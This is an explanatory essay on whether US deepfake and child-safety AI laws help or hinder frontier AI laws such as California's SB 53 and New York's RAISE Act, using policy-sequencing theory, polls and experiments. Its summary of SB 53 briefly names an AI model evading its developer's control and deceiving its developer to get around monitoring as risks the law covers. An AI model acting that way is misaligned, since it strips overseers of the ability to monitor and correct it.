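# Do Deepfake and Child-Safety AI Laws Lead to Frontier AI Regulation or Replace It?

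## Two kinds of AI law and the dispute over how they are related

A harm-specific AI law targets one named harm or one kind of victim. Laws against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) are the most common kind, and laws on chatbots that minors use are the fastest-growing. A frontier AI law puts duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because such a model might cause, or help someone cause, mass casualties or very large damage. By late 2026, nearly every American state had a harm-specific AI law, and three had a frontier AI law.

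People who work on AI policy disagree about how harm-specific laws affect frontier AI laws. Some expect the narrow laws to help bring about frontier laws by building coalitions, producing court rulings and giving enforcement agencies practice. Others expect them to hinder frontier laws, because legislators who have acted on deepfakes may feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies that dislike frontier regulation can offer to support a child-safety law as a less burdensome concession.

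### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became U.S. law on May 19, 2025. One part applies to people who publish intimate images and another to the websites that host them.

The criminal part makes it a federal offense to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the adult did not consent to publication, that the adult had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. For a forgery of a minor, they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or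 to arouse someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum term of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

The part on websites gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for people to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' own content, and to sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email services and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal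 duty as it would a rule against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The Act does not make it an offense to create a forgery and keep it private. It also puts no duty on the company that trained the image generator, unless that company also publishes the images or runs a covered platform. A covered platform has to remove an image only after a victim, or someone acting for the victim, complains.

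### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a different part of the industry and at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes it as a pared-down version of SB 1047, a bill by the same legislator that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

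The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

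Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

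A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models against theft and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

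Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The short list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only reportable incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

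SB 53 requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer departs from its framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes materially false statements about the framework. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

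New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The final version adopted California's $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Unlike California's law, it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and requires incident reports within 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

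### How many states have each kind

The number of states with a harm-specific law depends on which laws are counted. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, keeps two counts of deepfake laws. The narrower one, in *Deepfake policy in the United States*, covers sexual and other sensitive material, and only 18 of the states in it had laws on both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. The wider one covers deepfakes on any subject. By that count, every state except Alaska, Missouri and Ohio had a law in mid-2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025), and its *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year* reported no change in 2026. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts laws on political deepfakes, some of which courts have blocked.

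Chatbot laws are harder to count because the definitions vary. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), statutes usually define a companion chatbot as a system designed to simulate an ongoing human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's emotional life. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count only laws on companion chatbots. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, also list laws on mental-health chatbots and on chatbots in general, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. The source for frontier AI laws is the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

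| Subject of the laws | States | As of | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of any kind | 47 | May 2026 | Ballotpedia |
| Sexual deepfakes | 46 | January 9, 2026 | Ballotpedia |
| Political deepfakes | 31 | July 2026 | MultiState |
| Chatbots of any kind | 15 | August 28, 2026 | Gluck and Fryc |
| Companion chatbots | 12 | September 1, 2026 | Tobey and colleagues |
| Frontier AI | 3 | October 22, 2026 | American Enterprise Institute |

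Most of this legislation is recent. States passed 174 deepfake laws between 2019 and mid-2025, 82 percent of them in the last two years of that period. The chatbot figures understate how much legislatures did in the autumn of 2026, because California in September and New York in October added stricter chatbot laws to their existing ones. A later edition of the same tracker, Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for the year as of November 19.

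The third state with a frontier AI law is Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the bill's drafters modeled it on the bills in California and New York. Illinois appears on neither list of chatbot laws. It has a deepfake law, but so do 44 states with no frontier AI law, so we can infer very little from that.

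### What the two claims assert

The stepping-stone claim is that passing a harm-specific law makes a frontier AI law more likely, or better when it comes. The substitution claim is that passing a harm-specific law makes a frontier AI law less likely, later or weaker. Both are causal claims, so testing either one means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the legislature had not passed the harm-specific law.

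Let p₁ be the chance that a state passes a frontier AI law within five years of passing a chatbot law. Let p₀ be the chance that the same state would have passed a frontier AI law over the same five years if the chatbot law had failed. In terms of likelihood, the stepping-stone claim is that p₁ > p₀, and the substitution claim is that p₁ < p₀. Each state either passes the chatbot law or doesn't, so nobody can observe what it would have done in the other case.

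The timing of California's AI laws reveals little about whether one kind helped or hindered the other. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed a frontier AI law (SB 53), a companion chatbot law (SB 243) and an expansion of the state's protections against deepfake pornography (AB 621), all from one legislative session. Work on the narrow bills may have helped SB 53. But a legislature with a strong interest in technology and a worried electorate will tend to pass both kinds of law even if neither affects the other.

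The same session produced something that looks more like substitution, though on a smaller scale. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recount that he pointed to SB 243, a milder chatbot law, as the better approach. The weaker law thus gave him a reason to reject the stronger one, but it may not have been the deciding reason, since he also objected that AB 1064 might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. It is therefore unclear whether he would have signed AB 1064 without SB 243 as an alternative.

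The stepping-stone and substitution claims can both be partly right about the same law. In an invented example, a state has a 30 percent chance of passing a frontier AI law. A new chatbot law leads its attorney general to hire people who understand AI systems. That adds to the state's regulatory capacity (the staff, skills, legal powers, information and tools an agency can use to enforce a law) and raises the chance of a frontier law by 10 percentage points. But the chatbot law also convinces many voters that the problem is under control, which lowers the chance by 15 points, leaving it at 25 percent. Someone who correctly predicted the gain in capacity could therefore still be wrong about the net effect.

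Both claims, as worded, would also be true if a chatbot law delayed a frontier law by two years but the frontier law then arrived with better enforcement. Judging the overall effect would require weighing two years without frontier rules against better rules afterwards.

Deepfake and child-safety laws may also have no effect on frontier AI regulation. Different sponsors and committees may handle the two subjects, and a frontier bill may pass because of a chance event or a model text from another state, as in Illinois.

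### The channels through which one law could affect another

A harm-specific law could change the prospects of a frontier law most obviously by affecting public demand. Passing a law can relieve the pressure for further action, called a pressure-valve effect, or the campaign can teach voters that AI regulation is possible and leave them wanting more. The law could also affect coalitions. Parents' groups and child-safety organizations that learned to work on an AI bill may turn to frontier models next, or they may be satisfied and stop campaigning.

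Courts decide what legislatures may demand of AI companies. Later drafters can copy a harm-specific law that survives a challenge, and they are discouraged from copying one that fails. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked enforcement of AB 2839, a California law on election deepfakes. However, a ruling about political speech may have little bearing on a duty to report safety incidents, so the relevance of each case must be argued separately.

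The chatbot law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires developers to submit to an independent audit of their compliance, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers. If the two kinds of audit require similar enough skills, a profession that develops around chatbot audits might also audit frontier developers. An agency such as the FTC may learn from deepfake cases how AI companies work, or those cases may take up staff time that frontier enforcement would need.

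A developer that already runs compliance teams for chatbot laws has less to lose from another law, but it can also back a narrow bill to look cooperative while lobbying against a broad one. Legislators make explicit trades in which some members get the child-safety provisions they want and others get limits on what states may do about frontier models.

### Preemption and savings clauses

Such a trade is possible because federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A state might have one law that makes chatbot companies remind children every hour that they are talking to a machine, and another that makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. If Congress then forbade states to regulate AI models, the state could no longer enforce either law. But if Congress added an exception for state laws that protect children, known as a savings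 clause or carve-out, the state could still enforce the chatbot law, though not the one on catastrophes. The exception also makes the bill easier to vote for, since a member of Congress can support it without appearing to abandon children.

States can displace local law in a similar way. SB 53 overrides any California city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Under the same section, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

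A federal proposal from mid-2026 is fairly close to the invented example. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and laws about what happens after a product's release. Future of Privacy Forum concluded that the bar would most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve. It would be less certain that states could enforce a chatbot law that required changes to a model's training or testing before release.

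But the draft would also write most of the state frontier duties into federal law and add audits by licensed outside organizations every six months, so it is a poor example of pure displacement. If it passed, California would lose its own frontier law for three years, but its residents would be covered by the federal one. The effect on frontier regulation would depend on which law was stronger and on who enforced it.

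## How a first law can prepare the ground for a second

The most developed theory of how one law leads to another comes from climate policy. Economists have long held that a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but most government support for low-carbon technology came before any direct carbon price. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that this order helped California and the European Union politically. Supporting clean technology made it cheaper and built up industries that stood to gain from further emissions cuts.

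Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, turned the idea into a model. In their model, a government that can't pass a strict policy because of some barrier first passes a weaker one, whose effects lower the barrier enough for the strict policy to pass. They describe four kinds of barrier: the cost of the policy, opposition from the groups that would pay, government bodies that lack expertise or face too many vetoes, and free riding, in which activity moves to places with weaker rules. They say a policy "ratchets up" when it gets stricter over time and "ratchets out" when it spreads to new sectors, issues or jurisdictions.

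German solar power is a good example. In 2000 it needed support of around 500 euros per megawatt-hour. A law passed that year guaranteed producers a fixed price for renewable electricity, which gave manufacturers a protected market to learn in and helped bring costs down. The law also created companies and investors who wanted the policy to continue. Germany first aimed for 20 percent renewable electricity by 2020, and about a decade later it adopted a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

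Because one policy can follow another by coincidence, Pahle and colleagues require anyone who claims a sequence to identify the barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, later studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading to carbon pricing. This is some evidence for the theory, but the same pattern could arise if governments simply adopt the easiest policies first.

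### The four barriers in AI policy

A state that moved from a chatbot law to a frontier law would be ratcheting out, because the second law covers a different danger. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI than to climate. Solar subsidies and carbon prices reduce the same emissions, so a country that has only adopted subsidies is still closer to its goal. But a chatbot that no longer encourages self-harm may be just as useful as before to someone building a biological weapon. A chatbot law therefore prepares the ground for a frontier law only if it lowers a barrier that the frontier law also faces.

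A deepfake or child-safety law probably does little to lower the cost of complying with a later frontier AI law. Solar panels became cheaper because companies made a lot of them, but installing age checks and a procedure for responding to suicidal users doesn't make it any cheaper for a company to find out whether its model can help design a pathogen. The company may, however, be able to use the same staff to report incidents.

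A first law is more likely to help with overcoming opposition. A frontier law puts its costs on a few large companies and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else, and small groups usually organize more easily than large ones. Germany's solar law dealt with this problem by creating businesses that made money from the policy. A deepfake law creates no industry that would profit from frontier regulation, except perhaps some auditors. But the campaign for a deepfake law can leave behind a network of parents and advocates who know the legislators and have beaten technology companies once.

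Pahle and colleagues use the California Air Resources Board as their example of how existing institutions can help. The board had regulated smog for decades before it took on greenhouse gases, so it already had technical staff and a working relationship with the legislature. A state attorney general's office that enforces chatbot laws could grow in a similar way, if enforcing frontier AI laws is similar enough work.

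As for free riding, Pahle and colleagues suggest that a patchwork of state rules can hamper commerce until the national government steps in with a common rule. Both kinds of AI law could add to such a patchwork, but the national rule might be weaker than the state laws it replaced. The best evidence of one AI law lowering this barrier for another involves two frontier laws. When Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act argued in a joint statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), that California had shown such safeguards were possible and that New York should follow.

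### Child safety as a way into AI safety

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* states the stepping-stone claim for AI most directly. It was published the month after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the California bill on companion chatbots and children. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children and technology, told Transformer that concern about children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI". He said the conversation had previously been about how to win the race against China.

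Weiss also argued that some of the same rules would serve both causes. He compared AI products to car seats, which have to pass tests before going on sale. The original version of AB 1064 would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit, and Weiss thought that this kind of testing, applied broadly, could also help with weapons risks and loss of control. A test for sexual conversations with minors won't detect help with nerve agents, so the main thing to carry over would be the principle that companies must test before release. But the bill lost its audit requirement before it reached Newsom, who vetoed the weaker version.

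Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, distinguishes between regulating harms and regulating how companies build products. She prefers the second approach, usually called safety by design, because it can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She gives the example of commercial chatbots, which flatter their users in ways that make the chatbots persuasive. Adults are vulnerable to this too, so a design rule against it would protect everyone. This is a good argument for writing child-safety laws as design rules, but many legislatures have chosen narrower ones.

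Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, was glad that policymakers take child safety seriously but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Companies might then have to adjust their models to conflicting rules while other risks went uncovered. He would prefer federal requirements for transparency and auditing of frontier companies' safety practices, including those that address risks to children. The broad law would then come before the specific protections instead of after them, and the protections would fit inside it. Utah's HB 286 was an attempt to cover both child safety and frontier AI in a single bill.

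### People and groups who worked on both

If child-safety laws prepare the ground for frontier laws, some people should have campaigned for child-safety laws first and frontier laws later. Several people worked on both, but often not in that order.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill to protect children from chatbots, and Common Sense Media (2026) thanked its authors, Bores and Senator Kristen Gonzalez. For Bores, the frontier law came before this child-safety bill. Gounardes was working on both subjects at once. *In Major Win for NY Kids and Families* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that Hochul also signed his bill requiring warning labels on social media in December 2025, and that Common Sense Media had sponsored that bill.

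In California, the two laws had different lead sponsors. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Marc Berman wrote AB 621, the deepfake law. AB 621 was enacted on October 13, 2025 (California Family Council, *AB 621*, 2025), two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Experience with the new deepfake law therefore could not have shaped SB 53, though the campaign for it might have.

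There is more overlap among advocacy groups. In December 2024, Encode, a youth-led organization that campaigns for safe AI, started a petition with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It supported two federal bills: the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Encode (2024) called the campaign an "unprecedented alignment" of children's advocates, opponents of exploitation and technology policy specialists. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, became law four months later.

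Encode did not come to frontier AI through deepfakes, although the dates fit the stepping-stone claim. Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor of SB 53, described the bill's signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener, Encode and others, so Encode was very likely working on frontier regulation before it won anything on deepfakes. The deepfake campaign may still have brought it allies. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, has also moved toward child safety, with a model bill that relies on independent audits.

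The best evidence that child-safety groups will support a frontier law is the letter that Encode (2025) and 22 other organizations sent to Newsom on September 24, 2025, asking him to sign SB 53. The signatories included Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Rights4Girls. They argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and that children had suffered as a result. They wrote that the public would have learned about the harms sooner if SB 53's transparency rules and whistleblower protections had been in place fifteen years earlier. They also noted that technology companies were already building their most advanced models into services that millions of young people use.

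So the groups drew their lesson from a law that legislatures had failed to pass. They did not claim that a deepfake or chatbot law had shown them how to regulate AI. If regret about social media brought them to SB 53, the coalition might have formed even without any harm-specific AI laws. An early success could in principle have made them less worried.

The same argument reached New York within two months. A coalition letter of November 17, 2025 supporting the RAISE Act repeated a sentence from the California letter almost word for word (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). On December 12, more than 150 New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Their letter, published by The Tech Oversight Project, said that some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. Hochul signed the bill, but with revised text and much lower penalties.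 The parents may have helped save it from a veto, but they did not prevent companies from winning concessions.

None of these campaigns passes the test that Pahle and colleagues set. The barrier in California was Newsom's objection to SB 1047, the earlier frontier bill that he vetoed in 2024. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law. SB 53 was narrower and based on a report that Newsom had commissioned, which explains his change of mind reasonably well even if child-safety law played no part. The child-safety groups also gave him political cover, but it is hard to say how much that mattered.

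### Polls on child safety and on powerful models

A first law might also get the public used to AI rules, so that people who have lived with rules for chatbots find rules for frontier models unremarkable. But Americans already support both kinds of rules by large margins, so an early law has less public opinion to change.

Transformer's article cites a poll in which 90 percent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows* describes the question as a forced choice between protecting children from chatbots and preventing states from overregulating AI. Few people would choose the second, and we can't tell from the result which rules they want. Support for a specific rule is lower. In *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, a Common Sense Media report, Fazlullah,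 Grosshans and colleagues (2026) found that 95 percent of adults want to protect children from certain material and features online, but only "more than half" support age verification on AI products.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release or be free to choose. Voters preferred required review by 65 percent to 22, with majorities of both Democrats (70 to 19) and Republicans (62 to 24) in favor. When the question mentioned that government testing might slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over companies, 59 percent supported testing and 23 percent opposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults the same month and found that 89 percent favored independent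 review before deployment and 80 percent favored letting the federal government block a risky system.

If these figures are roughly right, public opposition isn't holding back frontier laws. A first law or the campaign for it could still make voters care more, so that doing nothing would hurt legislators politically. Weiss made a similar claim about getting safety onto the agenda, but survey questions about support don't measure how much voters care.

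A fair test of the habit argument would start by asking the same people about child-safety rules and about testing or licensing powerful models. The main findings of the AI Policy Institute and Verasight surveys don't cover child safety. A survey of 6,200 voters by the Institute for Family Studies comes closer. The Washington Stand's *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026) reports that the survey covered harmful chatbots and whether AI companies should face regulation and liability in general. But general regulation is not the same as testing frontier models.

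Even a poll with both questions would show only that the same people favor both kinds of rule, as anyone worried about AI is likely to. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 56 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18 percent were more excited than concerned. To find out whether a law changed anyone's mind, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after it passed and compare them with people in similar states that passed no such law.

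### Where the sequence breaks off

A legislator who has passed one child-safety law can always find another to work on. Bauer-Kahan followed her deepfake law with chatbot legislation in March 2026, together with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). California already had a frontier law by then, so she had less reason to write one. Still, her example shows how a sponsor can move from one harm to the next, with public support each time, without ever addressing catastrophic risk.

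A coalition can also break up when the subject is no longer children. The SB 53 letter is encouraging because its signatories endorsed even the provision on risks from models that companies use internally, which has no obvious connection to children. But signing a letter takes little effort compared with lobbying for a bill. Common Sense Media reported near-daily contact with lawmakers and two lobby days in Albany for New York's chatbot bill, and a group with limited staff has to choose which bills get that much work.

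The coalition may be more useful for defending frontier laws than for passing them. In 2010, California's renewable-energy companies helped defeat a ballot measure that would have undone the state's climate rules. Similarly, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) opposed a White House proposal to preempt state AI safety laws. The proposal would have threatened SB 53 as well as chatbot laws. A savings clause for child safety would strain this alliance, because it would spare the laws Common Sense Media cares about most.

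Supporters of a first policy sometimes oppose the next one. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable-energy coalition has opposed replacing subsidies with a stricter carbon price, since its members depend on the subsidies. Companies that sell age-verification systems could be in a similar position, because they profit from rules that treat minors differently and would gain little from rules that make a product safe for everyone.

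Such age-based rules also overlap least with frontier regulation. Weiss called age assurance, or establishing how old a user is, the "linchpin" of most regulation for children. Fazlullah and colleagues explain that it has become more necessary because most companies resist stronger privacy protections for all users. Under an age-based rule, a company can identify minors and restrict what they see while leaving the adult product alone. If the rule concerns flattery, for example, the company can turn it off for a fifteen-year-old and keep it for adults without changing how it trains or tests the underlying model.

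## Whether passing a narrow law reduces the demand for a broader one

A law that stops chatbots from flattering minors may leave many people feeling that the government has dealt with AI. The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the best-known account of this kind of reassurance in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wanted to know why large groups that had demanded regulation of business so often went quiet once a statute passed, even if it did little for them.

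*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) distinguishes between wanting resources from a policy, meaning goods or freedom to act, and wanting a symbol that a threat is under control. A small, organized industry follows the details of a law and cares about resources, while a large, unorganized public has only rough information and may be content with the symbol. Edelman applied this distinction to antitrust law, utility regulation and banking controls, in a passage quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's Econlib post *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman thought that such statutes mainly reassured voters, and that the reassurance let organized groups claim more than they otherwise could have. He also thought that the provisions that least affect who gets what tend to receive the most publicity.

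Symbolic legislation reassures the public while changing little. The Take It Down Act is symbolic only in part, because it helps someone whose image a platform must remove within 48 hours but changes almost nothing for a company training a frontier model. It would reduce the demand for a frontier law only if voters who believe the government has acted on deepfakes concluded that it has acted on AI in general. Some voters probably do conclude this, since people who don't follow the subject closely may think of AI as a single issue.

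Under Edelman's theory, a weak frontier law could reassure voters enough to prevent a strong one, just as a chatbot law could. SB 53, for example, lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

The theory is hard to test because people may be quiet for reasons other than satisfaction. Edelman himself noted that they may be indifferent or see no prospect of getting what they want.

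Attention can also fade without any law. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". A dramatic event alarms the public, which at first is enthusiastic about solving the problem. People then realize how much a solution would require, lose interest, and turn to a newer issue. If interest in AI regulation fell in the year after a state passed a chatbot law, the law might not have caused the decline. Downs also observed that agencies and programs set up at the height of attention often outlast it. This supports the stepping-stone claim, because a chatbot law passed at the peak could leave behind an enforcement office that still exists after the public has lost interest.

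The political scientist Allan McConnell has written about "placebo policies", which governments adopt to show they are doing something about a problem whose causes they don't address. He connects them with governments that are under pressure to act but have no good way to solve the problem. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, because legislators disagree about what a developer should have to do to prevent a catastrophe. A rule that chatbots must refer suicidal users to a crisis line is much easier to write.

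### Voters, legislators and committee time

A narrow law could make a broader one less likely by satisfying voters, or by satisfying legislators while voters stay worried. It could also use up time that the broader bill needed, even if nobody was satisfied.

There is little sign so far that narrow laws have reduced voters' demand for broader ones. By June 2026 the Take It Down Act was a year old and nearly every state had a law on sexual deepfakes, yet voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll that month still favored required government review of advanced models by a wide margin. This is weak evidence, since such polls don't measure how much voters care. What legislatures have done is slightly better evidence. California and New York each followed a first chatbot law with a stricter one, so the first did not end the demand for child protection in either state, but the remaining demand went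 into more child protection rather than broader AI regulation.

Legislators could lose interest even if voters don't. A sponsor who has passed a child-safety law can campaign on it, and a second AI law may add little to that. Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, warned in March 2026 that if several states passed chatbot bills he considered weak, legislators would "feel like they did their job" while minors remained unprotected, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. This was a prediction, and Hiner was campaigning for an alternative bill in Hawaii. He was also talking about a weak child-safety law displacing a strong one, as may have happened when Newsom cited SB 243 in vetoing AB 1064. His warning may not apply to frontier regulation, because a legislator who believes she has protected children from chatbots need not believe she has done anything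 about biological weapons.

Narrow bills also compete with broader ones for committee time. Many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and a bill that doesn't get a hearing in time usually dies. A technology committee that spends its hearings on chatbots has fewer left for frontier models, even if the chatbot bills fail. Comparing states that passed a chatbot law with states that didn't would therefore miss part of the effect. The loss may last only until the next session, so it seems more likely to delay a frontier bill than to defeat it permanently. It also didn't stop California from passing both kinds of law in its 2025 session.

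### Leicht's case against narrow fixes

Anton Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* makes the most developed argument for the substitution claim as it applies to children and chatbots. He wrote it after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide and OpenAI responded by announcing age detection and parental controls. Leicht thinks AI policy gets made at moments like this, when a tangible harm connects an abstract debate to something the public cares about. He worries that legislators will use up the moment on age gates and special modes for children.

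He expects such measures to fail. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or pester their parents into giving in. Others move to less careful products, as he says users did when Louisiana restricted access to pornography. He also points to Britain, where VPN downloads jumped after the Online Safety Act came into force. A VPN hides where a user is connecting from, which helps people avoid national rules. A separate children's product might even be worse than the adult one, because the company gives it less attention and parents assume it is safe.

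Leicht argues that a rule that fails in this way still helps AI companies, because it lets a developer respond to any new tragedy by claiming that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school did something wrong. He expects the companies to support narrow child-safety laws partly for this reason.

Leicht thinks the larger problem is that capable chatbots can influence everyone who uses them. A chatbot that reads someone's email and remembers years of conversation could shape their decisions at any age. Teenage suicides have drawn attention to this influence, and he thinks a law aimed only at teenagers would cause that attention to fade. He writes that "whack-a-mole solutions gradually strip political salience from important issues". He would rather use the momentum to pass a law under which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators to work out how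 companies should meet them.

Leicht's argument depends on the public blaming the parents when the next child is hurt. Otherwise his two main claims would conflict, because if age gates don't work, children will keep getting hurt and the subject will stay in the news. He offers no evidence that the public would react this way, and a jury or a newspaper might just as well conclude that the law was too weak. The repeated chatbot legislation in California and New York suggests that legislators, at least, have drawn that conclusion.

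He also overstates the failure of age limits when he says that they "really work nowhere". A rise in VPN downloads shows that some people avoid a rule, but not how many minors the rule stops. The broader law he has in mind also differs somewhat from SB 53, California's frontier AI law. He recommends licensed private regulators mainly for near-term harms, and his central example is persuasion, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. Legislators who took his advice might pass a good law on manipulative chatbots and still leave weapons and loss of control for later.

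### Experiments on crowding out

Researchers cannot observe what a legislature would have done if it had not passed a chatbot law, but they can randomly assign people to read about different policies and compare their answers. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change. They test whether a small measure reduces support for a larger one, an effect called crowding out.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such experiments in 2019. The large measure was a carbon tax, usually $40 per ton. The small one was a "nudge", a policy that steers choices without forbidding anything. Under this nudge, electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable power unless they opted out. In the earlier experiments, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, participants decided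 on one policy before they were offered the other.

| Experiment | People compared | Supported the tax without the nudge, or before it | Supported the tax alongside or after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-energy nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Green-energy nudge, tax described as costly | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement-savings nudge, tax described as costly | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Green-energy nudge decided first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
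| Same, among policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |

A repeat of the first experiment with 800 people found smaller drops of about eight points, which could have been due to chance. Hagmann and his colleagues pooled their environmental experiments and estimated the effect at 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to moderate. All the decisions were hypothetical, and most participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

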